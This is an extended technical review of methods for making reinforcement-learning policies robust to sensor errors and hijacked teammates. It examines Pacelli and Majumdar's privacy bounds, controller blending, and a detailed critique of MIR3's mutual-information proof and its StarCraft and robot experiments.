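The protection comes from the form of the exact solution and the smoothness of the cost. An average limit alone wouldn't provide it, since the robot with the mark on the wall also satisfies one. Eysenbach and colleagues derive a similar exponential form for their ideal encoder, with the expected return in place of the negative cost. But their trained encoder is a neural network that only approximates this ideal, and they don't show that the expected return varies smoothly with the state.

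When the pairwise limit holds at every step, it also protects against an attacker who chooses each alteration after watching the run so far. The probability of any run changes by at most a factor of e^ρ per step, so if rewards are never negative, the policy keeps at least a share e^(−Tρ) of its routine return over T steps. This is a worst-case guarantee for observation attacks, but it weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. At ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is 27% after 13 steps and 0.005% after 100. To guarantee 90% over 100 steps with the same l and α, the sensor error would have to stay within about a millimetre. In a long task, l is usually larger too, because H then includes future costs.

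### What Pacelli and Majumdar guarantee

Pacelli and Majumdar needed a weaker form of privacy because their robots can choose actions of any size and the cost function isn't smooth enough for extreme actions. They require the privacy inequality to hold only with a certain probability over the sensor's random errors. That probability doesn't account for an attacker, who has reason to choose the pairs of readings for which the inequality fails.

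Their main theorem bounds the extra expected cost caused by sensor error. For a single decision, it is at most

α·E[ exp( ρ + D(π‖π0) ) ].

The designer can calculate the bound before deployment from the policy's divergence from the prior and the size of the sensor's errors. But the bound doesn't fall to zero when the sensor is perfect. With α = 1 and a divergence of 0.5, the bound on the extra cost is then 1.65, though the true extra cost is zero. At ρ = 0.1 it is 1.82, whereas the simpler argument above gives a bound of 0.53 if the routine cost is 5. In this example, the theorem gives the tighter bound when the routine cost is above about 17.

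The probability that the guarantee fails adds up over the steps of a task. The published formula puts this probability at no less than 1 − e^(−ρ) per step, where ρ is a constant. At ρ = 0.1 that is 9.5% per step, which adds up to more than 100% over 13 steps and leaves no guarantee. If every available action meets the smoothness condition, the inequality always holds and this allowance for failure is unnecessary.

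### A wide gap and a noisy quadrotor

In one simulation, a robot had to find a short path through a wall with a narrow gap on the direct route and a wider gap farther away. It used the narrow gap when the penalty was weak and switched to the wider one, where an error in its position would matter less, as the penalty grew. It did so even though its planning problem included no sensor errors. Pacelli and Majumdar show the paths for two penalty strengths but report no collision rates with a faulty sensor.

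Pacelli and Majumdar tested the effect of sensor error on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must return to a hover. Each run lasted 13 steps, with normally distributed random errors in the position, angle and speed readings. They first simplified the physics to linear equations, for which they could compute the controller exactly. With perfect readings, the standard controller without a penalty performed best. With noisy readings, the penalised controller performed better, and the best penalty grew with the noise.

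In 100 trials with the full nonlinear physics, a moderate penalty again beat the standard controller when the readings were noisy, but the best penalty no longer rose steadily with the noise. The researchers suggest this may be because their algorithm only approximated the ideal policy. They picked the best penalty for each noise level from a range of values, an advantage a designer facing an unknown attacker wouldn't have. The experiments show that limiting information can help against random sensor error, but they don't test the guarantee, because the researchers left finding a practical way to evaluate their bounds to future work.

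## How does a penalty keep a policy near a robust action prior?

A penalty on the mutual information between a policy's history and its actions keeps the policy near its own average behaviour, which serves as a learned action prior. Li and colleagues use this prior for robot teams in their method MIR3. An entropy bonus keeps the policy near a uniform prior instead. Engineers can also supply a controller they designed to withstand disturbances, which is the only one of the three priors with a worst-case guarantee about how the system behaves.

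### The policy's own habits

Recall that mutual information is the average divergence of the policy from its overall action distribution:

I(h; a) = E_h[ D( π(a | h) ‖ p(a) ) ], where p(a) = E_h[ π(a | h) ].

Take a soldier in a strategy game such as StarCraft II that encounters two equally likely histories. It attacks with probability 0.9 after one and 0.5 after the other, and otherwise holds its position, so overall it attacks with probability 0.7. In nats, the two divergences are

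0.9·log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116 and 0.5·log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087,

and their average, the mutual information, is about 0.10.

A soldier that always attacks and one that decides by coin flip both have zero mutual information, so the penalty is the same for both and only the reward separates them. An entropy bonus, however, favours the one that decides by coin flip.

For any fixed prior q, the average divergence splits into two parts:

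E_h[ D(π‖q) ] = I(h; a) + D(p‖q).

With a uniform q, the first soldier's average divergence is 0.18 nats, of which 0.08 comes from its general preference for attacking. This preference term is never negative, so a policy's average divergence is smallest when the prior is the policy's own average. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) use this fact in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* to show that a KL penalty with a freely adjustable prior becomes a mutual information penalty. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) applies the same idea to tuning language models.

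### What the choice of prior changes

Suppose attacking yields 1.35 more reward than holding after the first history and 0.85 less after the second. Let λ be the penalty per nat. As in the two-armed bandit, the best policy weights each action's prior probability by exp(reward/λ). The table gives the probability of attacking after each history and the average reward relative to always holding.

| λ | Entropy bonus: attack probabilities | Entropy bonus: reward | Mutual information penalty: attack probabilities | Mutual information penalty: reward |
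|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79, 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61, 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Very large | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the penalty weight is above about 2.3, the soldier with the learned prior attacks regardless of the history, so an attacker who can swap one history for the other has no influence on it. Under an entropy bonus with λ = 3, the same swap still changes the attack probability by 0.18, and a stronger bonus makes the soldier choose almost at random. The learned prior does better here because one action is good on average. As with the mark on the wall, though, neither penalty limits the reaction to a history that never occurred in training.

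The guarantee against altered rewards also holds with p(a) as the prior, but the set of rewards it covers then depends on how often the policy takes each action.

### Learning the prior

The learned prior makes training circular because the policy depends on p(a) and p(a) depends on what the policy does after every history. Leibfried and Grau-Moya set the prior to the policy's average, recompute the policy from that prior, and repeat. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M after M rounds if the value estimates and the distribution of states stay fixed.

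In full reinforcement learning, changing the policy in one state also changes the penalty in all the others, so the usual convergence proofs, which rely on updating each state independently, don't apply directly. Leibfried and Grau-Moya's neural network version was competitive with other algorithms on simulated robots and beat soft actor-critic on the four-legged Ant, but these tests measured return under ordinary conditions, without attacks.

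*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a much simpler version for small tasks. After each action, the algorithm moves p(a), a running average of past actions, slightly towards the latest one. It then multiplies log π(a | s) − log p(a) by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. For the first soldier, attacking after the first history would lower the reward by 0.25 times the coefficient, while holding would raise it by 1.10 times the coefficient.

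### A controller as the prior

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, take the prior from control engineering. They blend the network's action with that of an existing controller:

u(s) = [ u_network(s) + w·u_controller(s) ] / (1 + w).

The blended action minimises the sum of its squared distance from the network's action and w times its squared distance from the controller's, so with w = 4 the controller contributes 80% of the action. For normally distributed actions with the same variance, these squared distances are proportional to KL divergences. Unlike the priors above, the controller keeps acting after training. When Cheng and colleagues used the squared distances only as a training loss, the results were worse and varied more between runs.

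Their guarantee requires an H-infinity controller, which engineers compute from a linear model of the system to limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. Cheng and colleagues treat the network's departures from this controller as one more disturbance. They prove that the state moves to within a certain distance of its target:

distance = (2/σ)·[ ‖P‖·C_D + ‖PB‖·C_π/(1 + w) ].

C_D limits the combined effect of disturbances and errors in the linear model, and C_π limits how far the network's action can be from the controller's. P and B come from the controller's design and the linear model, and σ is larger for a more robust controller. Suppose the model's errors contribute 1 to the distance and the network contributes 5 when w = 0. The total then falls from 6 at w = 0 to 2 at w = 4, but it never falls below 1 because increasing w doesn't reduce the model's errors.

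The proof uses an energy-like function that decreases whenever the state is farther away than the stated distance. Because the function's contours are ellipses rather than circles, the state can temporarily move beyond that distance. It can't leave the smallest contour that encloses the circle of that radius, and the published theorem doesn't account for this larger region.

This worst-case guarantee holds whatever the network has learned. It also covers an attacker who tampers with the network's inputs, provided the network's action stays within C_π of the controller's. It no longer applies if the controller receives the same false sensor readings, because the controller's own action is then wrong. A policy that stays near the target may still earn a low return.

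Even if the network finds the best action, blending at w = 4 moves the policy's action 80% of the way from there to the controller's. But it also reduces the policy variance caused by noisy training updates by a factor of 25.

Cheng and colleagues tested the guarantee on a pole balanced on a cart, using a controller built from a model whose masses and lengths were off by about 60%. Performance was best when w, the weight on the controller, was about 4. At lower weights, results varied widely between the six runs. At higher weights, the network had too little influence to improve on the controller. The largest deviation from the target shrank as w grew, as the theorem predicts.

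Blending also improved on the network alone in a car-following task based on real driving data and in a racing simulator. The controllers in those two tasks were simple rules without an H-infinity guarantee. A variant that relied more on the controller when the network's value predictions were poor did well on all three tasks. None of the tests included an attacker, because the aim was to make training more reliable.

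### Later controllers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) vary the controller's weight in a blended policy by state. The controller plans ahead with an estimated model and avoids states it predicts are unsafe. In simulations of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor and a cart with a pole, the blended policy had no failures in its first 100 training episodes. Soft actor-critic averaged 19 to 99 failures, depending on the task.

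The weight on the controller starts near 1, but in theory it falls to zero once the network has found the best policy. The method therefore protects the system during training but may leave the finished policy with little protection. The method also depends on the estimated model. In one glucose task, failures appeared when two of the simulated patient's parameters were at or below three-eighths of the model's values.

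*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the network can do instead of how much weight its output gets. A model predicts each sensor reading, and the network receives only the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. The network's architecture ensures that its response to a past difference dies away. With a suitable base controller and prediction model, this keeps the whole system stable whatever parameters the network learns.

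For comparison, Barbara and colleagues trained networks that received the sensor readings directly and added their output to the same base controller. Some looked stable over the length of a training run but became unstable in longer tests. The new design's strongest stability property can also fail when a system is nonlinear, only partly observed and subject to unknown disturbances, though the response to bounded disturbances stays bounded.

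Other recent methods also pair a network with a more dependable controller. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) treats the network's mistakes as a bounded disturbance for a robust controller to correct, much as Cheng and colleagues do. *Multi-CALF* (2025) and *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) combine a learned policy with another policy that has a statistical guarantee of reaching a goal. All these methods need a trustworthy controller from the start, and it is hard to provide one for a robot team that doesn't know which member is hostile.

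### MIR3's penalty for a team

The method in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* doesn't need such a controller. The loyal robots don't know which teammates are compromised, and the attacker has access only to the observations and actions of the robots it controls.

Training replaces the reward r with r − λ·I(h; a), where h and a are the histories and actions of the whole team. Li and colleagues derive this penalty from a proposed lower bound on a combination of routine and attacked performance. Their main version builds on MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each robot its own policy but lets the value networks see the whole team during training. Each round has six steps:

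1. Run the current policies for an episode without an attacker and store the results.
2. Train an estimator on the stored data to predict each robot's action from its history.
3. Use the estimator to calculate each robot's mutual information, and add up the results.
4. Subtract λ times this sum from the reward.
5. Update the value networks using the reduced reward.
6. Update the policies as MADDPG normally would.

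Only steps 2 to 4 are new, so the penalty also works with other team algorithms. Because each robot acts only on its own history, the sum in step 3 is at least the team's true mutual information, and it can be larger. If two robots always follow the same left-or-right signal, their joint mutual information is log 2, but the sum is 2·log 2. The sum therefore penalizes coordinated actions more than the true mutual information would.

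Li and colleagues argue that the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies to their method, because the penalty cancels out as an ordinary reward does. But the penalty cancels only while the policy stays fixed, so the argument doesn't resolve the circularity that Leibfried and Grau-Moya described.

### Estimating the penalty

The estimator in steps 2 and 3 is CLUB, an existing method for bounding mutual information from above. Its network T predicts the probability of an action after a history, and the estimate is

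E[ log T(a | h) ] − E[ log T(a′ | h) ],

where a is the action that actually followed h and a′ is an action drawn independently of h. If T knows the first soldier's exact probabilities, the estimate is −0.51 + 0.73 = 0.22 nats, more than twice the true value of 0.10. If T hasn't learned to use the history at all, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero. The formula therefore gives an upper bound only when T predicts well enough.

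The estimate can also become extremely large when a policy almost never takes an action after one history but often takes it after others. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that any λ above 0.0005 ruined performance both with and without attacks on one StarCraft map. With ten possible actions, a soldier's true mutual information is at most 2.3 nats, so the penalty at λ = 0.0005 would be at most about 0.001 per step. Unless the rewards were also very small, the estimates were probably far above the true values.

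MADDPG's policies are deterministic apart from exploration noise. When such a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, H(a | h) is zero, so the mutual information equals H(a), the overall variety of its actions. The penalty then pushes the soldier to use fewer different actions, whereas an entropy bonus would push it to use more.

For large teams, Li and colleagues replace the histories with the state s of the whole environment, so that one calculation covers every robot. The state can affect the robots' actions only through their histories, so I(s; a) can't exceed I(h; a). Li and colleagues mistakenly call it an upper bound, reasoning that the state contains more information than the histories.

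For example, suppose a robot turns left or right depending on which way a teammate moved ten steps ago, and the current state no longer shows that movement. Then I(h; a) is log 2 but I(s; a) is zero, so the penalty on I(s; a) does not discourage this dependence, which a hijacked teammate could exploit.

### Why fewer reactions might help

Li and colleagues give two reasons why the penalty should make a team more robust. One is that it removes unnecessary dependence on teammates. In the preprint, robots trained with ordinary MADDPG learned to gather in a tight group and wait for the rest. This works when every robot cooperates, but a hijacked robot never arrives, so the others wait forever.

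However, the penalty can't target only such habits, because it applies to every use of the history, whether it concerns a teammate or an enemy. All teammates are loyal during training, so waiting for them increases reward, and the penalty removes the habit only if the information behind it adds too little reward. The robots trained with the penalty in simulation still tracked the hijacked robot closely enough to chase it.

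The other explanation is that the learned prior gives the robots useful actions to fall back on. In StarCraft II, advancing and attacking are usually helpful, while the usefulness of more intricate tactics, such as several soldiers firing at the same enemy, depends on the situation. A soldier that stays near its average behaviour, like the one in the table at λ = 3, keeps attacking even when a teammate acts strangely.

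This explanation fits the gathering task less well. The robots start in random places, so they need to move in every direction about equally often. If their actions are directions in the arena, the learned prior is nearly uniform and the penalty works much like an entropy bonus. The prior is also learned entirely in routine training, and an action that usually helps among loyal teammates may be a bad choice beside a hostile one.

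### When a robot has to react

Some tasks require an agent to react closely to its teammates. For example, two robots might be carrying a beam. The leader turns left or right with equal probability, and the follower earns 1 for turning the same way and 0 otherwise. The follower's average behaviour is an even split between left and right, so it is no guide to which way to turn. With an exact mutual information penalty, the best policy matches the leader's turn 99% of the time at λ = 0.2, 73% at λ = 1 and 58% at λ = 3.

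Many methods for training teams therefore reward mutual information instead of penalizing it, for example between pairs of agents or between the state and the team's joint action. Li and colleagues reply that closer coordination can let one robot's failure spread through the team. That is a good reason to limit how much robots react to each other when a hijacking is likely, but a robot carrying a beam with a partner still has to know which way the partner is turning. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that when a task has only one or a few possible threats, training directly against them may work better than the penalty.

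## Does the proof for the mutual information penalty establish robustness?

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* describes MIR3's policies as "provably robust" against attackers absent from training. The proof gives a lower bound on a sum of performance without attacks and performance under attack. The bound is correct for discrete actions and nonnegative rewards, but under those conditions a tighter bound holds without the mutual information penalty. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that reducing mutual information will raise the return under attack.

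### The proposition

The objective comes from control as inference, a framework that Levine (2018) reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. It treats runs with more reward as exponentially more probable and looks for the policy whose runs best match those probabilities. This adds the policy's entropy to its return, so Li and colleagues work with

J(π) = R₀ + H₀ + average over takeovers of [ min over attackers of (R_A + H_A) ].

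R₀ and R_A are the expected returns without and with an attacker, here plain sums over the steps of a run. H₀ and H_A are the policy's entropy, added up over the histories that arise in each case. Proposition 1 states that

J(π) ≥ R₀ − λ·I(h; a)

for any λ of zero or more, with the mutual information measured in routine play and added up over the steps. MIR3 maximises the right-hand side during training. Nothing in it depends on the attack, not even on how many robots the attacker controls.

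### Three steps to the penalty

In the first step, Li and colleagues assume that defenders and attackers both choose actions by a softmax rule. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the defender picks it with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), and the attacker, who wants the opposite, with probability proportional to exp(−Q(a)). It follows that

log π_attacker(a) = −log π(a) + c.

When there are two actions, the attacker swaps the defender's probabilities. If the defender attacks the enemy with probability 0.9, a hijacked soldier does so with probability 0.1, and c is log(0.9 × 0.1), or −2.41. Li and colleagues treat c as a constant and leave it out, but it varies with the policy. For a defender that chooses each action with probability 0.5, c is −1.39.

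The softmax assumption is strong because Q here includes the effects of the takeover. A defender that follows it already favours the actions that work best under attack, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. The assumption also doesn't describe most of the policies in the experiments. MADDPG and QMIX, the two algorithms Li and colleagues mainly used, produce deterministic policies, whereas a softmax over finite values gives every action a nonzero probability.

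The second step turns the attacked half of J into a penalty. J contains −log π(a) for each loyal robot's action under attack, which on average is the robot's entropy. Li and colleagues replace it with +log π(a). With discrete actions a log-probability is never positive, so the replacement can't raise the total and the inequality still holds. But the new expression penalises loyal robots for acting randomly under attack, which J rewards. Li and colleagues then drop the rewards under attack, which is valid if their sum can't be negative. The bound then no longer contains the return under attack, which the method is supposed to protect.

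The attacked half is now just the average of log π(a | h) over the histories that arise under attack. To simplify it, Li and colleagues assume uniform coverage, which means that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible takeovers. They arrive at −H(a), the negative of the actions' overall entropy.

The third step adds this to the entropy from the routine half. Since H(a | h) − H(a) = −I(h; a), the sum is the mutual information penalty.

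This last step mixes two sets of histories. H(a | h) comes from routine play and H(a) from play under attack. Their difference is a mutual information only if both refer to the same histories. Suppose a robot always drives left in routine play, so its mutual information there is zero. Under attack it meets four new histories, equally often, and drives a different way after each. H(a) is then log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the steps above lead to R₀ − 1.39, whereas the proposition has R₀. Even with uniform coverage under attack, the histories in routine play would have to be uniform too, or at least produce the same mix of actions.

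### A tighter bound without the penalty

With discrete actions and non-negative rewards, the proposition is nevertheless true, and it doesn't need the three steps. All four terms of J are then zero or more, whatever the attacker does, so

J(π) ≥ R₀ + H₀ ≥ R₀ ≥ R₀ − λ·I(h; a).

This argument needs neither a softmax rule nor uniform coverage. Ordinary training (λ = 0) gives a bound at least as tight as any with a penalty, and adding an entropy bonus gives a tighter one, R₀ + H₀. At λ = 1, the proposition's bound is lower than R₀ + H₀ by exactly H(a), which Li and colleagues subtracted in the second step.

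Suppose the soldier from the previous section, who attacks with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.5 after the other, makes one decision and has a routine return of 1. The entropy of the soldier's action given the history is 0.51 nats, so J is at least 1.51. The proposition guarantees only 0.90, because it subtracts the mutual information of 0.10 instead of adding the entropy.

Solving the proposition for the attacked return gives a lower bound for this soldier of −0.61 minus the entropy under attack. But we already know that the return is at least zero, because rewards are never negative.

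Training on a lower bound can still be useful if the bound follows the true objective closely, since raising the bound then tends to raise the objective. Here the penalty comes from the two changes that loosen the bound most, which are reversing the sign of an entropy term and discarding the attacked reward. A policy with less mutual information has a higher bound, but its attacked return may be higher, lower or the same.

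### Where the inequality fails

Without those conditions on rewards and actions, the proposition can be false. One counterexample is a one-step task in which every action gives a reward of −5, with or without an attacker, and the policy always takes the same action. J is −10 because it includes the reward twice, while the bound includes it only once and is −5. Adding a constant to every reward can make the proposition true, and doesn't change the best policy if all runs have the same length, but it doesn't make the proposition more informative.

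Continuous actions cause a similar failure because a probability density can exceed 1, so its entropy can be negative. If a robot draws its speed from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, the entropy of that distribution is about −3.2 nats. If every reward is also zero and the robot ignores its history, the bound is zero but J is about −6.4. Li and colleagues' quadrotor and robot-gathering tasks both use continuous actions, so the proof as written doesn't cover them.

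### A teammate that stops working

A small example shows what the bound misses. A robot's team earns a reward of 1 if somebody opens a gate. In routine play a teammate always opens it, and the robot, which can see whether the teammate is working, stays at its own post. Consider two policies that differ only in whether the robot opens the gate itself or stays at its post if the teammate stops.

| | Robot takes over | Robot stays |
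|---|---|---|
| Routine return | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information in routine play | 0 | 0 |
| Bound in the proposition | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case attacked return | 1 | 0 |
| J | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual information if both histories are equally likely | 0.69 | 0 |

No quantity computed from routine runs can distinguish the two policies, as with the mark on the wall that never appeared in training. The proposition holds for both policies with the same bound, even though one team withstands the attack and the other receives no reward.

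If uniform coverage also applies to training, it rules the example out, because the teammate would be idle in half of all histories and the policies would no longer look alike. But the penalty would then favour the wrong policy. It would be 0.69λ for taking over, which requires reacting to the teammate, and zero for staying put. If training also included the rewards from the runs with an idle teammate, the average return would be 1 for the robot that takes over and 0.5 for the one that stays, so the better policy would win for any λ below about 0.72. However, the robot would then have learned from the reward to take over, and training would no longer be routine.

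Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove a result of the same kind. They study how to learn the equilibrium of a game between two opponents from a fixed set of recorded plays. In their example, each player has two actions, and the first player wants the reward to be high and the second wants it to be low.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
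| Player plays 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player plays 2 | 0 or 1 (never recorded) | 0.75 |

If the missing reward is 0, the first player's best guarantee is 0.25, from action 1. If it is 1, the best guarantee is 0.75, from action 2. The records are identical in the two games, so no algorithm can distinguish the games, however many plays are recorded. Cui and Du show that the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other. Routine team data show loyal robots only with loyal teammates. The parallel isn't exact, because Cui and Du's players see the whole state and robots in a team don't, but partial observation is unlikely to make the missing data less important.

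### Does exploration fill the gap?

Loyal teammates do misbehave a little in training, because reinforcement learning algorithms try random actions. *MIR2* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, sets QMIX's share of random actions to fall from 100% to 5% over 100,000 steps, in a training run of 4 million.

That gives some coverage of brief mistakes but almost none of a sustained attack. With ten possible actions and 5% exploration, any particular move that a teammate's policy wouldn't choose occurs about once in 200 steps. A hijacked robot can make a specific sequence of ten such moves every time, but the chance of exploration producing that sequence in ten steps is about 1 in 10²³, or 1 in 10 billion if every action is random.

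Ordinary play may also prepare a policy for some failures. In the StarCraft tasks from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a soldier can't tell whether a teammate it no longer sees is dead or far away. Soldiers die in normal battles, so a policy gets practice at fighting on without a teammate. It gets much less practice beside a living teammate that works against it, and that teammate's last action is included in the observations of every ally that can see it.

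Li and colleagues connect attacked performance to routine data by importance sampling, which weights each recorded action by how much more likely it is under attack. Their formula uses only the weight for the current step. If a loyal robot stops with probability 0.1 and a hijacked one always stops, two stops in a row should have a weight of 10 × 10 = 100, but the formula gives 10. Multiplying the weights from every step would correct this, but reweighting cannot account for histories that never occur in routine play.

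The term "uniform coverage" also means something different in the paper Li and colleagues cite for it, Chen and Jiang's *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which studies learning from a fixed set of data. Chen and Jiang assume that no policy can make any combination of state and action more than C times as likely as it is in the data, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C. Their condition applies to the training data, whereas Li and colleagues' applies to the histories that arise under attack. Even Chen and Jiang's condition is demanding. A few bad policies can make C grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the data cover the good policies well, as *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) points out, and an attacker would choose exactly those bad policies.

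### Li and colleagues' reply

Li and colleagues concede that uniform coverage may not hold in practice. They reply that many papers on learning from fixed data make a similar assumption. They add that their own tests violate uniform coverage, since each involves only one or two attackers. MIR3 still did better than the alternatives in those tests. *MIR2* also concedes that the bound can be loose and leaves a more general proof to future work.

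The appeal to experiments is reasonable, and the next section examines the results. But results obtained where the theorem's assumption fails don't support the theorem, even though they support the method.

They also argue that assuming all histories are equally likely is an advantage, because it takes every scenario into account and "eliminates corner cases". *MIR2* explains that a designer who knows nothing about the attack can at least avoid overlooking any case this way. That would be a sensible way to choose training scenarios, but in the proof the assumption only describes the histories that attacks produce, and MIR3 never trains on them. The assumption also fits badly with a worst-case attacker, who would steer the team towards the histories where it does worst.

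### What a stronger theorem would need

A useful theorem would bound the attacked return itself. One can be derived by combining Chen and Jiang's kind of coverage with the argument used earlier for policies that run without observations. Suppose no attack makes any robot's history more than C times as likely as in routine play. The divergence between a robot's policy and its action prior is never negative, so its average under attack is at most C times its routine average, which is the mutual information. Pinsker's inequality then gives, for returns between 0 and R_max,

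attacked return ≥ attacked return of the priors − R_max·√(C·I/2).

Here I is the mutual information summed over all steps and loyal robots, and "the priors" means a team whose loyal robots ignore their histories and draw each action from their average behaviour at that step. Both returns under attack are worst cases. In this bound, less mutual information does help, provided the priors do well under attack.

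The coverage requirement remains severe. With I = 0.02 nats for a whole run and C = 1, the team can lose at most 10% of R_max relative to its priors. With C = 100, it could lose all of R_max. At the exploration rate above, C is at least 200 if a hijacked teammate chooses one move and at least 40,000 if it chooses two. In the gate example, C is infinite, and the prior, which always stays at its post, earns nothing under attack anyway.

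The other route is a limit that holds for every pair of histories, so that coverage no longer matters. Pacelli and Majumdar use a limit of this kind, differential privacy, against sensor errors. A version for teams could guarantee that a hijacked robot hardly influences its teammates' choices, but not that the team copes with the damage the robot does directly. It would also prevent the robot at the gate from taking over, because taking over is a strong reaction to a teammate.

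## How do these policies fare against trained attackers, next to adversarial training?

The proof doesn't establish robustness, so the evidence for MIR3 comes from its experiments. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, teams trained with the mutual information penalty withstood attackers better than teams trained with five methods that prepare for attacks. However, some of those methods had used much milder attacks in training than the teams faced in the test, and adversarial training has improved since. In a 2026 comparison that didn't include MIR3, StarCraft teams trained against one broad kind of disruption also coped well with several attacks they hadn't seen in training.

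### An extra soldier for each team

Li and colleagues used six maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. They found that a team couldn't win once an attacker controlled one of its soldiers, so they gave the team an extra soldier. A map with three marines on each side became four against three, which left three marines that the attacker didn't control to fight three enemies. With two attackers, the team had five marines.

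Soldiers in this benchmark can move, stop, attack enemies or use a special ability such as healing. A hijacked soldier therefore can't shoot its teammates, but it can hold its fire, get in their way and mislead them. Because the extra soldier makes up for the lost firepower, a team that ignores the hijacked soldier has a reasonable chance of winning. This setup is a sensible test of whether a team can avoid being misled, which suits a method that makes soldiers rely less on one another, but it is a weaker test of whether a team can make up for a missing member.

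### What the rival methods train against

| Method | What it prepares for in training |
|---|---|
| M3DDPG and ROMAX | Worst-case changes to the actions of all teammates at once |
| ERNIE | Small worst-case perturbations, through a smoothness penalty |
| ROM-Q | Takeovers of particular agents |
| EIR | Takeovers, by learning to recognise unreliable teammates |
| MIR3 | No attack |

All the methods used the same network design and shared training settings. M3DDPG and ROMAX depend on MADDPG's value network, so Li and colleagues couldn't combine them with QMIX. EIR needs a policy that chooses actions at random, so it doesn't appear in the StarCraft tests.

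The list contains no entropy bonus or other penalty that works purely in routine conditions, so the experiments can't show whether mutual information is a better quantity to penalise than a simpler one. In a side experiment on two StarCraft maps, Li and colleagues replaced their mutual information estimator with three alternatives, one of which measures how far the policy is from a fixed normal distribution instead of from its own average behaviour. The original estimator gave the best results under attack, but all the alternatives gave reasonable protection. The learned action prior may therefore matter less than the explanation in terms of useful habits suggests.

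### Results in StarCraft

Li and colleagues trained a new attacker against each frozen team, and the attacker could see only what its own soldier saw. MIR3 outperformed every rival method on all six maps, with both MADDPG and QMIX, and did about as well as ordinary training when there was no attacker. It also outperformed the rival methods when there were two attackers.

In recordings of the four-against-three map, ordinary MADDPG soldiers under attack walked forward without shooting and died. The other defences with MADDPG mostly prevented this, but their soldiers no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy, and they lost. MIR3's soldiers did concentrate their fire. With QMIX, the soldiers in every rival team wandered back and forth without attacking, while MIR3's wandered less.

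The advantage had limits. On a larger map, with nine marines against eight, all the methods generally did worse, and MIR3's soldiers sometimes failed to pick the same target. QMIX teams were also weaker under attack than MADDPG teams. Li and colleagues suspect this is because QMIX assumes every agent contributes positively to the team, which a traitor does not.

These attackers learned by trial and error from the team's reward, without needing gradients through the defenders' networks. The flat loss surfaces that made bottleneck classifiers look robust therefore wouldn't have stopped them in the same way. On the four-against-three map, however, each score averages 20 attacks on only five trained teams, so the published 95% confidence intervals are too narrow if they treat all 20 results as independent.

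### Quadrotors and ordinary faults

Li and colleagues also trained swarms of simulated quadrotors with MAPPO, a team version of PPO whose policies choose actions at random. The two tasks, "static same goal" and "swarm vs swarm", had one or two attackers. MIR3 again did best under attack without losing routine performance. EIR also did well and usually identified the unreliable quadrotors, but Li and colleagues think it had too little practice with each possible takeover to respond well.

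They then tested three faults that involve no attacker, using MADDPG on two StarCraft maps:

- Random noise with a strength of 0.3 affected every soldier's observations at every step.
- Each soldier repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of choosing a new one.
- The computer opponent's difficulty rose from level 7 to level 9.

MIR3 handled these faults better than ordinary MADDPG and the adversarially trained teams. The adversarially trained teams did somewhat better than ordinary MADDPG, but not significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that preparing for a worst case protects well against that case but does little against everyday faults. This may be true of the methods they tested, but later results with other forms of adversarial training are more favourable.

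### Ten real robots

For the gathering task, Li and colleagues trained both the teams and the attackers in simulation, then loaded them into ten real robots. They ran each method ten times from the same starting positions. MIR3's mean reward was 14.29% higher than the best rival's. Its robots gathered without following the attacker, while the attacker misled at least one robot in every other defended team. Several robots in the ordinary MADDPG team malfunctioned, and the team failed to gather.

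The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because a percentage difference in reward depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If one team scores 7 and another scores 8, the difference is 14.3%, but adding 10 to both scores would reduce it to 5.9%.

The real robots also had to cope with both a hostile teammate and motors, friction and position readings that differed from the simulation. MIR3 may have done better partly because its policies handled the change from simulation to reality well, which would be useful but isn't resistance to an attacker. The attacker went through the same change, so it was probably no longer the worst one possible.

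The simulated and real results both favour MIR3, but the behaviour behind them also differed. In simulation, MIR3's team chased the fleeing attacker, while the M3DDPG, ROM-Q and ERNIE teams moved slowly towards it and stopped far away. The real robots didn't chase it.

### What the penalty costs

The preprint gives the training time per epoch in seconds. The StarCraft columns are for the four-against-three map.

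| Method | StarCraft, MADDPG | StarCraft, QMIX | Ten-robot gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | – | 2.16 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | – | 2.82 |

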